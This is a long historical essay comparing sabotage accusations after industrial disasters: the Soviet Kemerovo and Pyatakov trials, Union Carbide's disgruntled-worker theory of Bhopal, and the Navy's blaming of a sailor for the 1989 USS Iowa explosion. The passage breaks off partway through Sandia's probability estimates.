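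The trial opened in Novosibirsk in November. Prosecutors accused one of the nine defendants, the German engineer Emil Stickling, of preparing a fascist coup. Stickling admitted the charges in a secret session after interrogators threatened to have his Russian wife executed. Interrogators also tortured other engineers into appearing as witnesses, including Mikhail Stroilov, who had received the Order of Lenin a year earlier for his mining inventions.

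Much of the defendants' testimony described a badly run mine. According to *Moscow Trial*, a press report from that November, some admitted neglecting to ventilate it. Methane seeps out of coal, and without enough fresh air it builds up until a spark sets it off. The prosecution's own case therefore contained a complete explanation of the explosion that required no plot. But one defendant, Lyashchenko, said he had sabotaged the ventilation pit and organized the explosion, according to *Sabotage Admitted*, another newspaper report of the hearings. Another man, Leonenko, said he had been promised a car, an apartment, a gramophone and a camera for his wrecking and had received only the camera.

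Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government, quoted such testimony at greater length in a speech to the party's Central Committee in early 1937, *Lessons of the Wrecking, Diversionist and Espionage Activities of the Japanese-German-Trotskyite Agents* (Molotov, 1937). Several of the confessions came from the Kuzbass, including one by Alexei Shestov, a mining official who had already been shot. Shestov said that the wreckers' most effective method at Prokopyevsk had been to leave the pillars of coal in place and not fill the empty spaces. He said this had wasted at least half the coal and started fires that were still burning.

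That was a fairly accurate account of how officials had let the mines operate. Landau found in the archives that the 1933 commission had warned against leaving the spaces unfilled, and that officials had then ordered some Prokopyevsk pits to go on doing so because they wanted the coal. Shestov also confessed to letting unskilled workers run the machinery, in a coalfield that replaced its entire workforce about twice a year. His facts were largely true, but his claim that he and his accomplices had arranged it all to do harm was false.

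The other confessions Molotov quoted have the same structure. An engineer in the Urals said that managers at a copper mine had known the old workings were heating up and had "deliberately refrained" from sealing them off. Without the word "deliberately", this would describe negligence, and the only evidence of intent was the engineer's own confession.

The accused could not clear themselves by showing that they had tried to fix the problem. V. A. Yakovlev, the former director of a metalworks in Chelyabinsk, had told his superiors that a badly designed roof was collecting snow and rain. In his confession he said that he had reported the roof to hide his own part in it. The meetings he had called and the letters he had written about a misplaced press became part of the disguise too. Ordinary explanations for accidents could also be treated as signs of sabotage. The technical director of a works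 in Rostov said that he had orders to blame a fatal gas leak on an inexperienced repair crew. After that confession, evidence that the crew really was inexperienced would seem to confirm the plot.

### From Kemerovo to the Moscow trial of January 1937

Stalin's prosecutors used the Kemerovo trial to reach much more important people. Yakov Drobnis, who helped run a chemical works in the town, testified for the prosecution in November 1936. In January 1937 he was a defendant in Moscow, along with Stroilov, Shestov and the director of the chemical works, Boris Norkin. The main defendants were Georgy Pyatakov, the deputy head of the heavy industry ministry, and Karl Radek, a prominent communist journalist.

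The supposed chain of command now ran from the mine through Pyatakov to Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival, and to German and Japanese intelligence. A Soviet newspaper, Zaria Vostoka (1937), reported that Stroilov had coordinated his wrecking plan with German agents and that Norkin had cleared his own with Pyatakov. It also blamed the conspirators for 63 deaths in railway accidents. The court sentenced thirteen of the seventeen defendants to death.

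Landau describes how the Kuzbass newspaper printed letters from workers who called the explosion murder and demanded "merciless punishment". The workers wrote these letters collectively, while party committees watched. The accident might have turned miners against the government, but it had become a reason to support it.

### Who drove the accusations?

Historians disagree about how much of this came from Stalin. Fitzpatrick (1983) complained that Western scholars had long thought of the Soviet Union as a machine run from the top, and so saw little reason to study regional and bureaucratic politics. Since then, historians have mostly disagreed about how far local officials and ordinary workers had their own aims.

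There is a strong case that the early trials were controlled from above. Vidumsky (2011), in *From Inzhener to ITR*, reviews two explanations of Stalin's motives. Sheila Fitzpatrick argued that Stalin wanted to stir up class war against engineers trained before the revolution. Kendall Bailes argued that he wanted to discredit moderates in the party who opposed his economic policy. If either is right, Stalin used the failures in the mines mainly to attack people he was already against, rather than to escape blame for accidents.

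James Harris's *The Great Urals* argues that regional leaders had pressed Moscow for investment and promised output that they could not deliver. As they fell behind, they hid the shortfall and protected themselves by blaming the managers and engineers below them. Parts of Molotov's speech fit this account, showing factory directors and local party officials accusing each other, as both had reason to do. Birman, the director of a steelworks in Dnepropetrovsk, had written to Moscow to complain that local party officials were blaming factory directors for all the trouble. Molotov agreed that this was one-sided, but said that Birman could see faults only in party officials.

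A 2009 review of Wendy Goldman's *Terror and Democracy in the Age of Stalin* summarizes her research on workers, which drew on the archives of the Soviet trade unions, which had 22 million members. Until the autumn of 1936, union and party branches in the factories took little interest in hunting for enemies. The party had recently checked its members' papers twice, and only 3,324 people, or 8.8 percent of those it expelled, lost their membership for supporting Trotsky or Grigory Zinoviev, another opposition leader. Ordinary workers did not think the political trials concerned them.

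Goldman argues that the Kemerovo trial changed this, because the victims were now workers. Miners and factory hands had real complaints about ventilation, housing and broken machines, and their unions no longer defended them. A charge of wrecking gave them a way to make officials listen. In the earlier article *Stalinist Terror and Democracy* (2005), Goldman traced party orders down through the unions and found that many ordinary people took part in the repression. It is still unclear whether they believed in the wreckers or only found the charge useful.

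Goldman also disagrees with Harris and several other historians, including J. Arch Getty, about the union elections and secret ballots that the leadership introduced in 1937. They think Stalin used these to turn ordinary members against regional bosses and bring the bosses under control. Goldman thinks he had the narrower aim of removing former members of the opposition, whom local leaders were protecting, and that the campaign then spread much further than he had planned.

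These accounts can be combined fairly easily because they explain different stages. The regional police invented the Shakhty plot, and Stalin made it a national event. Local officials made the first arrests at Kemerovo, and Moscow linked the case to Pyatakov. The low number of political expulsions before the autumn of 1936 is good evidence that pressure from the top was necessary. Miners had held the same grievances for years without denouncing anyone as a spy. But once the pressure came, frightened managers and angry workers supplied far more names than the police could have found alone.

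### Did Stalin believe it?

Historians now have many of Stalin's private papers from the time of the trials, but they still disagree about whether he believed the accusations. He wrote to colleagues about wreckers and foreign plots in much the same way as he spoke about them in public, so if he was lying, he was also lying to people he had no need to deceive.

In October 1930 Stalin wrote to Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, the head of the secret police, about the testimony Ramzin had given in prison. He told Menzhinsky to make the alleged foreign invasion and its timing central to further interrogations, and he suggested reasons why the invaders might have postponed it. Stalin may have been improving a story he knew was false, or he may have been a suspicious man who believed the first confession and wanted details. Either way, the interrogators learned what he expected to hear, and they had the means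 to make prisoners say it.

Stalin may therefore have deceived himself. He suspected a conspiracy, his police extracted confessions that described one, and he took the confessions as proof. The evidence against the charges is much clearer. The archives contain records of torture and threats, and the accident figures and safety warnings that Landau found explain the fires and explosions without German sabotage.

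### The effect on engineers and output

The Soviet Union had about 15,000 engineers from before the revolution when the arrests began. Vidumsky gives estimates of 2,000 to 7,000 engineers arrested between 1928 and 1932. If nearly all of them came from the older group, the police arrested roughly 13 to 47 percent of that group during a severe shortage of technical staff. About 60,000 new engineers graduated during the First Five-Year Plan, but most had trained in a hurry and in one narrow specialty. The older engineers who kept their jobs stopped criticizing official plans.

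In 1931 Stalin called off the campaign. Engineers received better pay and more privileges, and the number of arrests fell. In a speech that Rothstein quotes, Stalin said that many former wreckers had come over to the Soviet side, so that active ones were now "very few in number". This allowed him to reverse the policy without withdrawing the accusation, and to bring it back whenever he needed it.

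Earlier that year Stalin had asked who was to blame for the spread of wrecking and had answered, "We are to blame." He meant that communist managers knew too little about technology to catch the wreckers. He thus accepted the lesser blame for letting the enemy in and avoided the greater blame for setting impossible targets.

By 1937 the accusation had a serious problem, which was that industry was doing rather well. Heavy industry had exceeded its plan for three years in a row. Some managers concluded that talk of wrecking must be exaggerated, and Molotov set out to refute them. He gave three reasons why a met target did not disprove wrecking:

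- A wrecker has to do some useful work, or he will soon be caught.
- Thousands of honest workers can meet a target in spite of a few wreckers.
- Many of the targets had been too low.

The first two points are reasonable, since a real saboteur would want to look productive and a large factory can survive one bad manager. But if a factory full of wreckers would meet its plan about as often as an honest one, output figures cannot show which kind it is. Good output could no longer clear anyone, yet prosecutors went on using poor output as evidence of guilt.

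Molotov's speech meant that engineers could be accused of wrecking whether they warned about technical limits or ignored them and had an accident. In his third point, he described experts who had said that sulfuric acid plants could not produce more, or that the railways could not carry more freight without new investment, and called them wreckers who had disguised their aims with technical arguments. In the same speech, he blamed wreckers for 200,000 defective tires that a factory in Yaroslavl had made by skipping the usual tests.

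Molotov saw that managers could abuse the accusation of wrecking. "Whenever anything goes wrong they will say that the wreckers are to blame," he warned, and he called for a serious investigation of the facts in each case. Yet he rejected the findings of a commission of senior officials that had gone to the Urals that February to look for wrecking at the building site of a huge railway car factory. The commission reported that wrecking had not happened on a large scale, and it did not list a single instance. While it was still at work, the former head of the project, who was already under arrest, had made a new confession. Molotov cited this confession when he accused the commission of political short-sightedness, and his accusation showed members of later commissions what they were expected to find.

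It is hard to say how much the arrests of 1936 and 1937 damaged production. Molotov admitted that the Donbas mined less coal in the first two months of 1937 than a year earlier, and he blamed its managers. Fear of arrest may have made those managers worse at their jobs, but two months of figures are not enough to establish that. Coal output in the Kuzbass kept growing, to 17 million tons in 1937 and 21 million in 1940, even though the state arrested or executed over 70 percent of the coalfield's leading staff.

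Accidents in the Kuzbass fell after the purge. Landau mentions that in the same years the mines began to fill their empty spaces more widely and to install protective iron plates. The state's own commission had recommended these measures in 1933, before the state killed or imprisoned many of the engineers. Someone who believed the sabotage charges could take the fall in accidents as proof that the police had caught the right people.

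### What the trials can teach about other organizations

The Soviet cases are a poor guide to how often false claims of sabotage succeed elsewhere, because Stalin's government controlled every newspaper, court and laboratory and so could keep the chance of exposure near zero. A chemical company in a democracy has to deal with plaintiffs, insurers, reporters and regulators, and it cannot use torture to get confessions. Its motives are also simpler, since it mainly wants to avoid paying for an accident, whereas Stalin was using the trials to destroy rivals and frighten a profession.

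The confessions have no real equivalent in a company's case either, although there are weaker pressures. An employee who fears dismissal or wants a settlement may sign a statement that suits the employer. One test, drawn from the Metro-Vickers trial, is whether a witness says the same thing once the employer can no longer punish or reward him.

The method used at Kemerovo, on the other hand, could be used to blame saboteurs for almost any industrial accident. Nearly all accidents involve a missed inspection, an untrained worker or a valve in the wrong position, and a saboteur could have arranged any of these. Showing that the physical facts are consistent with sabotage therefore proves very little. Anyone alleging sabotage needs evidence of intent that does not come from people they control, and an explanation of why the known safety problems would not have caused the accident anyway. Old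 maintenance records and inspectors' warnings are the best places to look for those problems, as the 1933 commission's advice on the Kuzbass mines shows.

The Soviet Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Pyatakov and his fellow defendants in June 1988, half a century after the trial. Stalin had died in 1953 and Molotov in 1986.

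## Union Carbide's sabotage theory of the Bhopal disaster

Just after midnight on December 3, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city in central India, and killed thousands of people. An Indian company, 50.9 percent owned by the American chemical firm Union Carbide, ran the plant. Union Carbide later said that a disgruntled worker had caused the disaster by deliberately running water into a storage tank. Unlike the Soviet state, it could not silence people who doubted its claim, and they have disputed it for four decades.

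### How the gas escaped

The plant made its pesticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and whose vapor stays near the ground. MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water. As it warms, it also starts to react with itself, which gives off more heat. Plants therefore store it between −10°C and 0°C, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

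Tank 610 at Bhopal held about 41 metric tons of MIC that night. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarizes Union Carbide's own technical report, which gives this sequence:

1. Between 1,000 and 2,000 pounds of water got into the tank and started a reaction.
2. The heat broke down chloroform, which a production fault had left in the MIC at 24 or more times the permitted level. The products corroded the steel tank, and iron from the steel sped up the reaction.
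3. At 11:00 p.m., just after a change of shift, the pressure in the tank was 1.7 bar. The operator took this as normal because it was within the usual range, but it had been 1.1 bar forty minutes earlier.
4. Soon after 12:15 a.m. the pressure reached the top of the gauge's scale. A supervisor ran to the tank, felt heat coming off it, and heard rumbling and the screech of the safety valve.
5. Gas escaped through the valve for about two hours, while the contents of the tank passed 200°C.

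The plant had several defenses against such a reaction. The table shows their condition that night, based on the same summary and on *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014), by a chemical engineer who visited the site.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold and slow any reaction | Off since June; the tank was at about 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
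| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October |
| Flare tower | Burn gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service, with a pipe missing |
| Water spray | React with gas in the open air | Too weak to reach the top of the stack |

The tank was also at least 70 percent full, although the design called for no more than half. Accounts differ on why managers had turned off the refrigeration. Macleod writes that they did it to save money. In *Bhopal*, an article in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, a former Union Carbide employee writes that they did it to make the plant safer, because the pump feeding the refrigeration unit kept leaking MIC.

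The gas covered about two-thirds of the city, according to Jayaprakash's *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster* (2010). Estimates of the dead vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. India's first lawsuit, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Government of India Sues Union Carbide on Bhopal Plant Disaster*, put the number at 1,700. The National Research Council puts immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) estimates that as many as 10,000 people died within three days and more than 22,000 in all, because people kept dying of their injuries for years.

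### How the company's explanation changed

Union Carbide first explained the disaster in public on March 20, 1985, at its headquarters in Connecticut. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, said somebody might have let in the water deliberately, but noted that the company had not used the word "sabotage". He imagined a person who starts a small fire to see the fire engines come, and added, "I can't impute malice here at all."

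The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* also quotes Ron Van Mynen, who led the company's investigation, as saying that a worker could have mistakenly connected the tank to a water outlet instead of the nitrogen outlet beside it. The company admitted that the refrigeration, the alarm and the flare had been out of action. Anderson blamed the plant's Indian staff for this and said that headquarters had not known.

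Some Union Carbide people in the United States suggested that the culprit was a Sikh terrorist. An American audience might well have found this plausible, because Sikh bodyguards had assassinated India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, about a month before the leak. The plant's manager, J. Mukund, said there was "no reason to believe" it, according to Weisman's *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, a New York Times report from December 1985. His dismissal carries some weight because he himself favored the sabotage theory, which might have helped him answer the criminal charges he was facing. Union Carbide's later statements blamed an employee with a personal grievance.

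Until November 1985, Union Carbide had said only that it could not rule out sabotage and that the water might have entered by accident, according to a press report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1985). That month its vice president for safety, Jackson Browning, told a conference in London that the company had "all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act". Anderson then told employees that a deliberate act by someone at the plant was the only plausible explanation.

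The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* describes the company's argument at the end of 1985 that the reaction needed 120 to 240 gallons of water, and that only a person could have put that much into a sealed tank. That much water weighs 1,000 to 2,000 pounds, which is the estimate in the March report, so it is not obvious why the company's conclusion had become firmer. It may have had new evidence that it was keeping for court, but it had not yet suggested who might have had a motive.

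In August 1986, Union Carbide said that its pretrial investigation was focused on a disgruntled employee, according to Time magazine. The London Times had already reported that this man might have been trying to spoil a batch of MIC after an argument with his supervisor. Michael Ciresi, a lawyer for the Indian government, said that Union Carbide had leaked the story to a London reporter and had paid for the reporter's trip to the United States. In a Reuters report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education, Ciresi challenged the company to give the employee's name to the Indian authorities.

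Union Carbide (1987) then published a document subtitled *Setting the Record Straight on Employee Sabotage and Efforts to Provide Relief*. In May 1988, Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little made the fullest technical case for sabotage in a paper, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, presented at a chemical engineering conference in London. Union Carbide had commissioned the firm's work. Kalelkar argued that someone had removed a pressure gauge from tank 610 and attached a water hose in its place.

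### The lawsuits behind the statements

| Date | Union Carbide's account | The litigation |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Water entered by accident or on purpose; no malice alleged | Cases from across the US are before one federal court in New York; India sues there in April |
| November and December 1985 | A deliberate act is the only plausible explanation | The court is about to hear argument on whether the cases belong in India |
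| August 1986 | A disgruntled employee did it | The US court has sent the cases to India in May; India is about to sue in Bhopal |
| December 1986 | Sabotage is part of its formal defense | It files a counterclaim against the Indian and state governments |
| December 1987 | India cannot accept the fact of sabotage | India files homicide charges while a civil settlement is reportedly close |
| May 1988 | Kalelkar's paper | The civil and criminal cases are both pending in India |
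| February 1989 | | The civil case settles for $470 million |

A great deal of money depended on which country heard the case. In July 1985 Union Carbide asked the New York court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the witnesses and evidence were in India and that the Indian side only wanted an American trial because American juries were more generous. A saboteur suited the argument for a trial in India better than a design fault did, because the witnesses to a quarrel on the night shift would all be in Bhopal, while some of the people who knew how the plant had been designed worked for the parent company in the United States.

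These dates are limited evidence, however, because the company was a defendant within weeks of the disaster, and almost anything it said would have fallen close to some event in a lawsuit. Investigators also tend to grow more confident as they learn more, and Union Carbide's investigators had started with very little information. Van Mynen complained in March 1985 that his team had been unable to interview the workers promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*.

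Lawyers disagreed about whether a sabotage claim would help the company in court. *Paying for Bhopal* (Mokhiber, 1985), a hostile account by an American attorney, calls sabotage the only effective defense against strict liability, the rule that makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took proper care. Ciresi thought the claim would make no difference, because anyone who keeps something so dangerous must stop it from escaping, whoever lets it out. In December 1986, in a case about another gas leak, India's Supreme Court adopted a rule close to Ciresi's position, with no exceptions. Union Carbide had filed its counterclaim blaming sabotage earlier that month (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide Files Counterclaim on Liability in Gas Disaster*, 1986).

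The claim could still be useful outside court. Several lawyers told the Los Angeles Times in late 1985 that Union Carbide was taking an aggressive position to bring about a settlement. India had already rejected $300 million. The case eventually settled for $470 million, about 14 percent of the $3.3 billion that India had claimed. Muralidhar (2004) dates the settlement order to February 14 and 15, 1989. Plaintiffs often ask for far more than they expect to get, and no one can say how much the company's story about the worker reduced the settlement. Because the case settled, no civil court ever ruled on whether the story was true.

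### Did the water come from a hose or from pipe washing?

The main rival explanation is that the water came from routine cleaning. Earlier in the evening, workers had been washing filters about 60 meters from the tank. They were supposed to seal off the pipe with a metal disk before starting, but had not. On this theory, the water backed up into a vent pipe shared by several parts of the plant and flowed to tank 610.

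Macleod writes that the official Indian study, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), accepted this explanation. Many workers also testified to it. On November 30, operators had tried and failed to raise the pressure in the tank with nitrogen, a further sign that it was not properly sealed. *Loss Prevention Bulletin* reasoned that the water had probably come in the same way the nitrogen was getting out.

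Supporters of the hose theory say that water from the pipe washing could not have reached the tank. It would have had to climb about seven meters and travel about 150 meters, past valves that should have been closed, and they argue that the pressure was too low. Two months after the disaster, investigators drilled into the lowest point of the vent pipe and found no water. The former Union Carbide employee writing in JPT thinks that simple pressure calculations rule out the washing theory.

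Macleod is less sure. Nobody knows which valves the workers opened and closed while washing the filters. The runaway reaction could have blown the water out of the vent pipe, or the water could have leaked out through faulty joints. These answers are reasonable, but each explains away an awkward fact without adding evidence that water came down the pipe.

The evidence for a hose is circumstantial. A pressure gauge was missing from the tank, someone had left a water hose running, and the log sheets appeared to have been altered. There was also a report of a commotion during a tea break. History Today's *Clearing the Fog* adds that a worker elsewhere in the plant reportedly overheard MIC operators talking about water entering through a pressure gauge.

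History Today objects that many parts were missing from the plant because of poor maintenance, so one missing gauge proves little. It adds that Kalelkar's report does not identify the worker who overheard the remark or the people he overheard, and that the report dismisses much eyewitness testimony as unreliable while depending on other testimony to support sabotage. In 1995 India Environment Portal's *A decade old lie bared* described a book by a former plant operator that contained statements from 15 workers rejecting the company's story, including one from the man the company blamed. The workers had an interest in the dispute too, since the washing theory blames managers for cutting staff and ignoring procedure, and altered logs would suggest that someone on the shift had something to hide.

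The Indian scientists also disputed the amount of water. Srinivasa Varadarajan, who led the government's study, said that a little water and a trace of iron would have been enough to start the reaction. If so, the company's argument from the size of the leak would fail. But Union Carbide's chemists had reproduced the tank's residue by adding a single dose of water to MIC and chloroform, and Macleod reports that most people now accept that about one metric ton of water entered the tank. She adds that the experiment does not rule out other ways of producing the same residue, such as water seeping in over several weeks.

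The Indian report that went to Parliament in December 1985 blamed the plant's design, materials and instruments, and the lack of a safe way to dispose of unstable MIC. An accompanying press release called the sabotage theory "obviously an afterthought", according to another article reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1985). This was not quite fair, because Anderson had raised the possibility of a deliberate act in March.

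India was not a neutral investigator. Its government was suing Union Carbide for as much as it could get, and a design fault would implicate the American parent company, which had the money. Its police had seized the company's documents and kept outsiders away from the site. Neither side could cite an independent inquiry. Sivasankaran Srivastava, the company's research director in Bhopal, said that "both sides have to say what they are saying". The Indian government's chief police investigator told reporters in late 1985 that nobody on earth knew for certain what had happened.

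### A hose would not prove malice

Even if somebody did connect a hose to tank 610, that person may not have meant any harm. Union Carbide itself suggested an innocent explanation in March 1985, when Van Mynen said a worker might have confused the water and nitrogen outlets. Browning thought this unlikely because the outlets had different colors, labels and sizes. Macleod replies that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars, despite similar precautions.

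In *Rethinking Bhopal*, Kenneth Bloch, an American process safety specialist, accepts Kalelkar's account of where the water went in but thinks the worker was doing a job he had been told to do. By his account, the seals on the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks leaked so often that the plant stopped using the pumps and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. To do this, operators had to close the tanks' vents, which let air reach pipes that the nitrogen had previously kept dry and free of oxygen. The pipes were made of iron to save money, so they rusted, and the rust caused MIC to form solid deposits that blocked them.

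Water dissolves these deposits, so Bloch says workers had got used to unscrewing pressure gauges, attaching hoses and flushing out the pipes. By December 1984 a blocked valve was probably keeping tank 610 from holding pressure, and the plant could not use the MIC inside it. In his reconstruction, a supervisor gave a temporary operator a sketch showing where to attach the hose. The operator closed a valve to protect the tank, but deposits stopped it from shutting fully, and the water ran into the tank.

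This would explain the missing gauge, the hose and the tank's failure to hold pressure, with no need for a saboteur. It would also give the workers a reason to alter the logs afterward. But Bloch is inferring what people intended from how the equipment worked. Neither his account of the supervisor's instructions nor Kalelkar's account of a grudge has settled the matter. Bloch's account does show that evidence for the hose is separate from evidence for malice, and Union Carbide's argument for malice was weak even though its argument for the hose was fairly good.

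Varadarajan asked why a saboteur would have known the danger of mixing water with MIC when, he said, the company's safety manuals did not mention it. Mukund answered a similar point by saying that the plant regularly told workers to keep water out of the equipment because it formed solids that blocked the pipes. A worker who had learned only this might have used water to ruin a batch without imagining that it could kill anyone, including his own neighbors. That explanation fits the company's later story about a grudge, but it also means that the plant had not taught its workers how dangerous MIC was.

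### Why the safeguards failed

Whoever let in the water did not turn off the refrigeration in June, disconnect the alarm or remove a pipe from the flare. The water explains why the reaction began, but not why it went unnoticed for more than an hour and then released tons of gas over a sleeping city. Those failures resulted mostly from decisions that managers had made over the previous months and years.

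According to Macleod, Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect a plant against deliberate malice. A saboteur can defeat safety equipment by cutting the power or blocking a valve, but nobody has suggested that the worker at Bhopal did anything like that. He allegedly added water to the tank, and the plant's safeguards were meant to handle a reaction there whatever its cause. Keeping MIC cold, for example, slows its reaction with water regardless of how the water got in.

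The best reply is that the safeguards might not have been enough even in good order. Writing in JPT, a former Union Carbide employee estimates that gas was flowing through the scrubber at four or five times the rate it was built for, and he doubts that the plant's defenses could have handled so much water. Macleod thinks that working equipment would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. Their views still overlap, because the former employee believes in the saboteur but concludes that the main cause was the failure to run the plant as its designers had intended. His judgment counts for more because he accepts the company's theory.

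Bloch also points out that the plant had fewer independent safeguards than it appeared to. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. At Bhopal, the refrigeration depended on the circulation pump. The temperature alarm was of little use without refrigeration, because a warm tank would set it off all the time. Operators also needed the pump to move MIC into the spare tank. A broken pump could therefore disable all three safeguards, and the pump's seals had never lasted more than a month of continuous use.

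The company had received warnings about the general danger. In May 1982 a team from the United States inspected the Bhopal plant and reported a "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials", according to Mokhiber. Bloch describes a survey of the company's sister plant in West Virginia, which reached managers in September 1984 and warned that leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the MIC tanks there. A later company statement, in the Deccan Herald's *Union Carbide says executives not to blame for Bhopal*, said that the plant's management could not have foreseen or prevented the sabotage. Management may not have been able to foresee one worker's grudge, but Union Carbide's own inspectors had warned managers about the danger of water entering an MIC tank less than three months before the disaster.

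Responsibility for the safeguards is still open to argument. Union Carbide said it left most safety matters to its Indian subsidiary. Edward Munoz, a former head of the subsidiary, swore in an affidavit that in the early 1970s the parent had insisted on large storage tanks when the Indian company wanted only small containers. The National Research Council cites research finding that the local government knew of some of the safety problems but was reluctant to act against a large employer. None of these disputes depends on who put water in the tank. The sabotage story drew attention away from several years of management and toward what one man did that evening, which, in terms of the decision rule set out earlier, was its main value to the company.

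### The convictions and what is still in dispute

In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted the Indian subsidiary and seven of its former managers of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the men to two years in prison, the maximum, and released them on bail while they appealed. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that none of them had served any time. Anderson and Union Carbide itself never appeared before the court.

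Business Standard's *Don't blame us* noted that after the verdict, Union Carbide's website still said that a saboteur had caused the leak and that the Indian authorities knew who he was. The Los Angeles Times (1987) had described the company's suspect as not yet identified. The company never took the man to court. Years later, a lawyer for the plant's former production manager was still blaming sabotage at a hearing in Bhopal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*.

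How the water got in is still unknown. So is the exact mixture of gases that came out, which has made it harder to treat the survivors and judge their claims. Union Carbide described the condition of the refrigeration, alarm and flare at its first press conference, so that is not seriously disputed. Macleod thinks it is now too late to settle the other questions. In the days after the leak, nobody properly preserved the physical evidence or took detailed statements from everyone on the shift, and by the time investigators could compare the workers' accounts, every party had a stake in the litigation.

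## Disasters at sea, in a refinery and on a railway that were blamed on enemies

Nobody outside the lawsuits had the access needed to test Union Carbide's account of Bhopal. In the four cases below, a navy, a state oil company or a government also blamed an enemy for a disaster, or hinted that one was responsible. Other investigators then examined the claim, though some saw far more of the evidence than others.

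### USS Iowa, 1989

The USS Iowa was a Second World War battleship that the US Navy brought back into service in 1984. On April 19, 1989, during an exercise northeast of Puerto Rico, five bags of propellant exploded in the center gun of the ship's second turret while the crew was loading it, killing 47 sailors.

The crew loaded a 16-inch gun with a powered rammer, which pushed in the shell at about 14 feet per second and then the powder bags at 1 to 2 feet per second. One sailor controlled the speed with a hand lever. The crew then closed the breech, the opening at the back of the gun. On the Iowa, the powder ignited while the breech was still open, so the blast came back into the turret.

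In September 1989, after an inquiry led by Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig had most probably put a detonating device between two of the bags. Hartwig, the gun captain who supervised the loading of the center gun, had died in the explosion.

Much of the case against Hartwig concerned his character. According to the Navy's own account, Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-029-4*, suspicion began with a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary. Milligan's report did not mention that Hartwig had bought the policy more than two years earlier. Hartwig owned two publications on dirty tricks and improvised explosives, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrote a psychological analysis that cast suspicion on him. One sailor implicated him under intense questioning but retracted the statement when investigators asked him to sign it.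 Navy officials kept citing it anyway. Leaks to the press alleged a failed love affair between Hartwig and the shipmate, but no evidence of one ever emerged.

The physical evidence was residue on the shell's rotating band, a copper ring that grips the inside of the barrel. Navy investigators first took it for the remains of an electronic timer, but the FBI's laboratory disagreed. Two days before the Navy's top officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, endorsed the report, technicians at a Navy center in Crane, Indiana, confirmed that there had been no timer. In October the technical team instead proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool. The Navy changed its account of the weapon without reconsidering the suspect, so its confidence in Hartwig's guilt can't have depended much on the residue.

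The Navy had a lot to lose if the gun or the powder was at fault. It had spent about $435 million per ship to reactivate four battleships, according to *Battleships* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The Navy's own inquiry had also found that only 13 of the 51 positions in the Iowa's turret that required a qualified sailor had one. The crew was taking part in unauthorized gunnery experiments, and the powder bags in the gun carried a printed warning against using them with shells of that weight.

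The Navy did not hide these faults. Milligan's report recommended possible punishment for the captain and other officers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iowa Sailor Seen as Lonely, Troubled* reported at the time. But the report maintained that none of the faults had caused the explosion. One of the admirals who endorsed it worried that the faults would "create an impression of laxity and disregard" among "non-expert critics".

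#### What Sandia found

Hartwig's family, other bereaved relatives and members of Congress objected to the finding. Several of those members had asked GAO to investigate, and it turned to Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that works for the Department of Energy. Sandia had no role in running the battleships and did not answer to the Navy. Starting in late 1989, its scientists looked for signs of a device and for an accident that could have set off the powder.

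In its first report, in the spring of 1990, Sandia could neither prove nor disprove that there had been a chemical device. The evidence improved that November, when the Navy found the shells from the turret's left and right guns, which it had lost during the first investigation. These guns had not exploded, so residue on their shells would show what was normal in the turret. Sandia's final report, which GAO published as GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), describes the results:

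- All three shells carried steel wool that Sandia could not tell apart, along with similar amounts of calcium and chlorine.
- The same materials were in grooves at the front of the center gun's shell, where a seal had kept out the products of the explosion. They had therefore probably been there beforehand.
- The steel fibers had not melted, as they should have done in the heat of the blast.
- The supposed traces of brake fluid matched a cleaning liquid called Break-Free. The Navy used it to maintain the guns, and had poured a large quantity into the barrel to free the stuck shell.

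Sandia concluded that there was "no explicit physical evidence" of a device in the gun. The Navy had run test explosions to see what traces a bomb would leave, but it did not have the neighboring shells, which would have been the most useful comparison.

#### How ramming could ignite the powder

Both sides agreed that the rammer had pushed the powder bags too far into the gun (an overram). Sandia proposed that an overram at high speed could have set off the powder.

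Each bag held about 94 pounds of propellant pellets, most of them standing upright, and had a pouch of black powder sewn to its base. To bring a bag up to the right weight, workers laid a few extra pellets on their sides at the top, in a "trim layer". If the rammer crushed the bags against the shell fast enough, pellets in this layer could break and throw burning particles into the black powder of the next bag. The danger was greatest when the layer had between one and about twelve pellets.

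Sandia used data from about 600 smaller tests and the Navy's full-scale ones to estimate how likely this was:

1. The chance that five bags picked at random from the Iowa's powder included a sensitive one in a dangerous position was 0.166, or one in six.
2. The chance that such a charge would ignite when rammed at 14 feet per second was about 0.087, or one in eleven.
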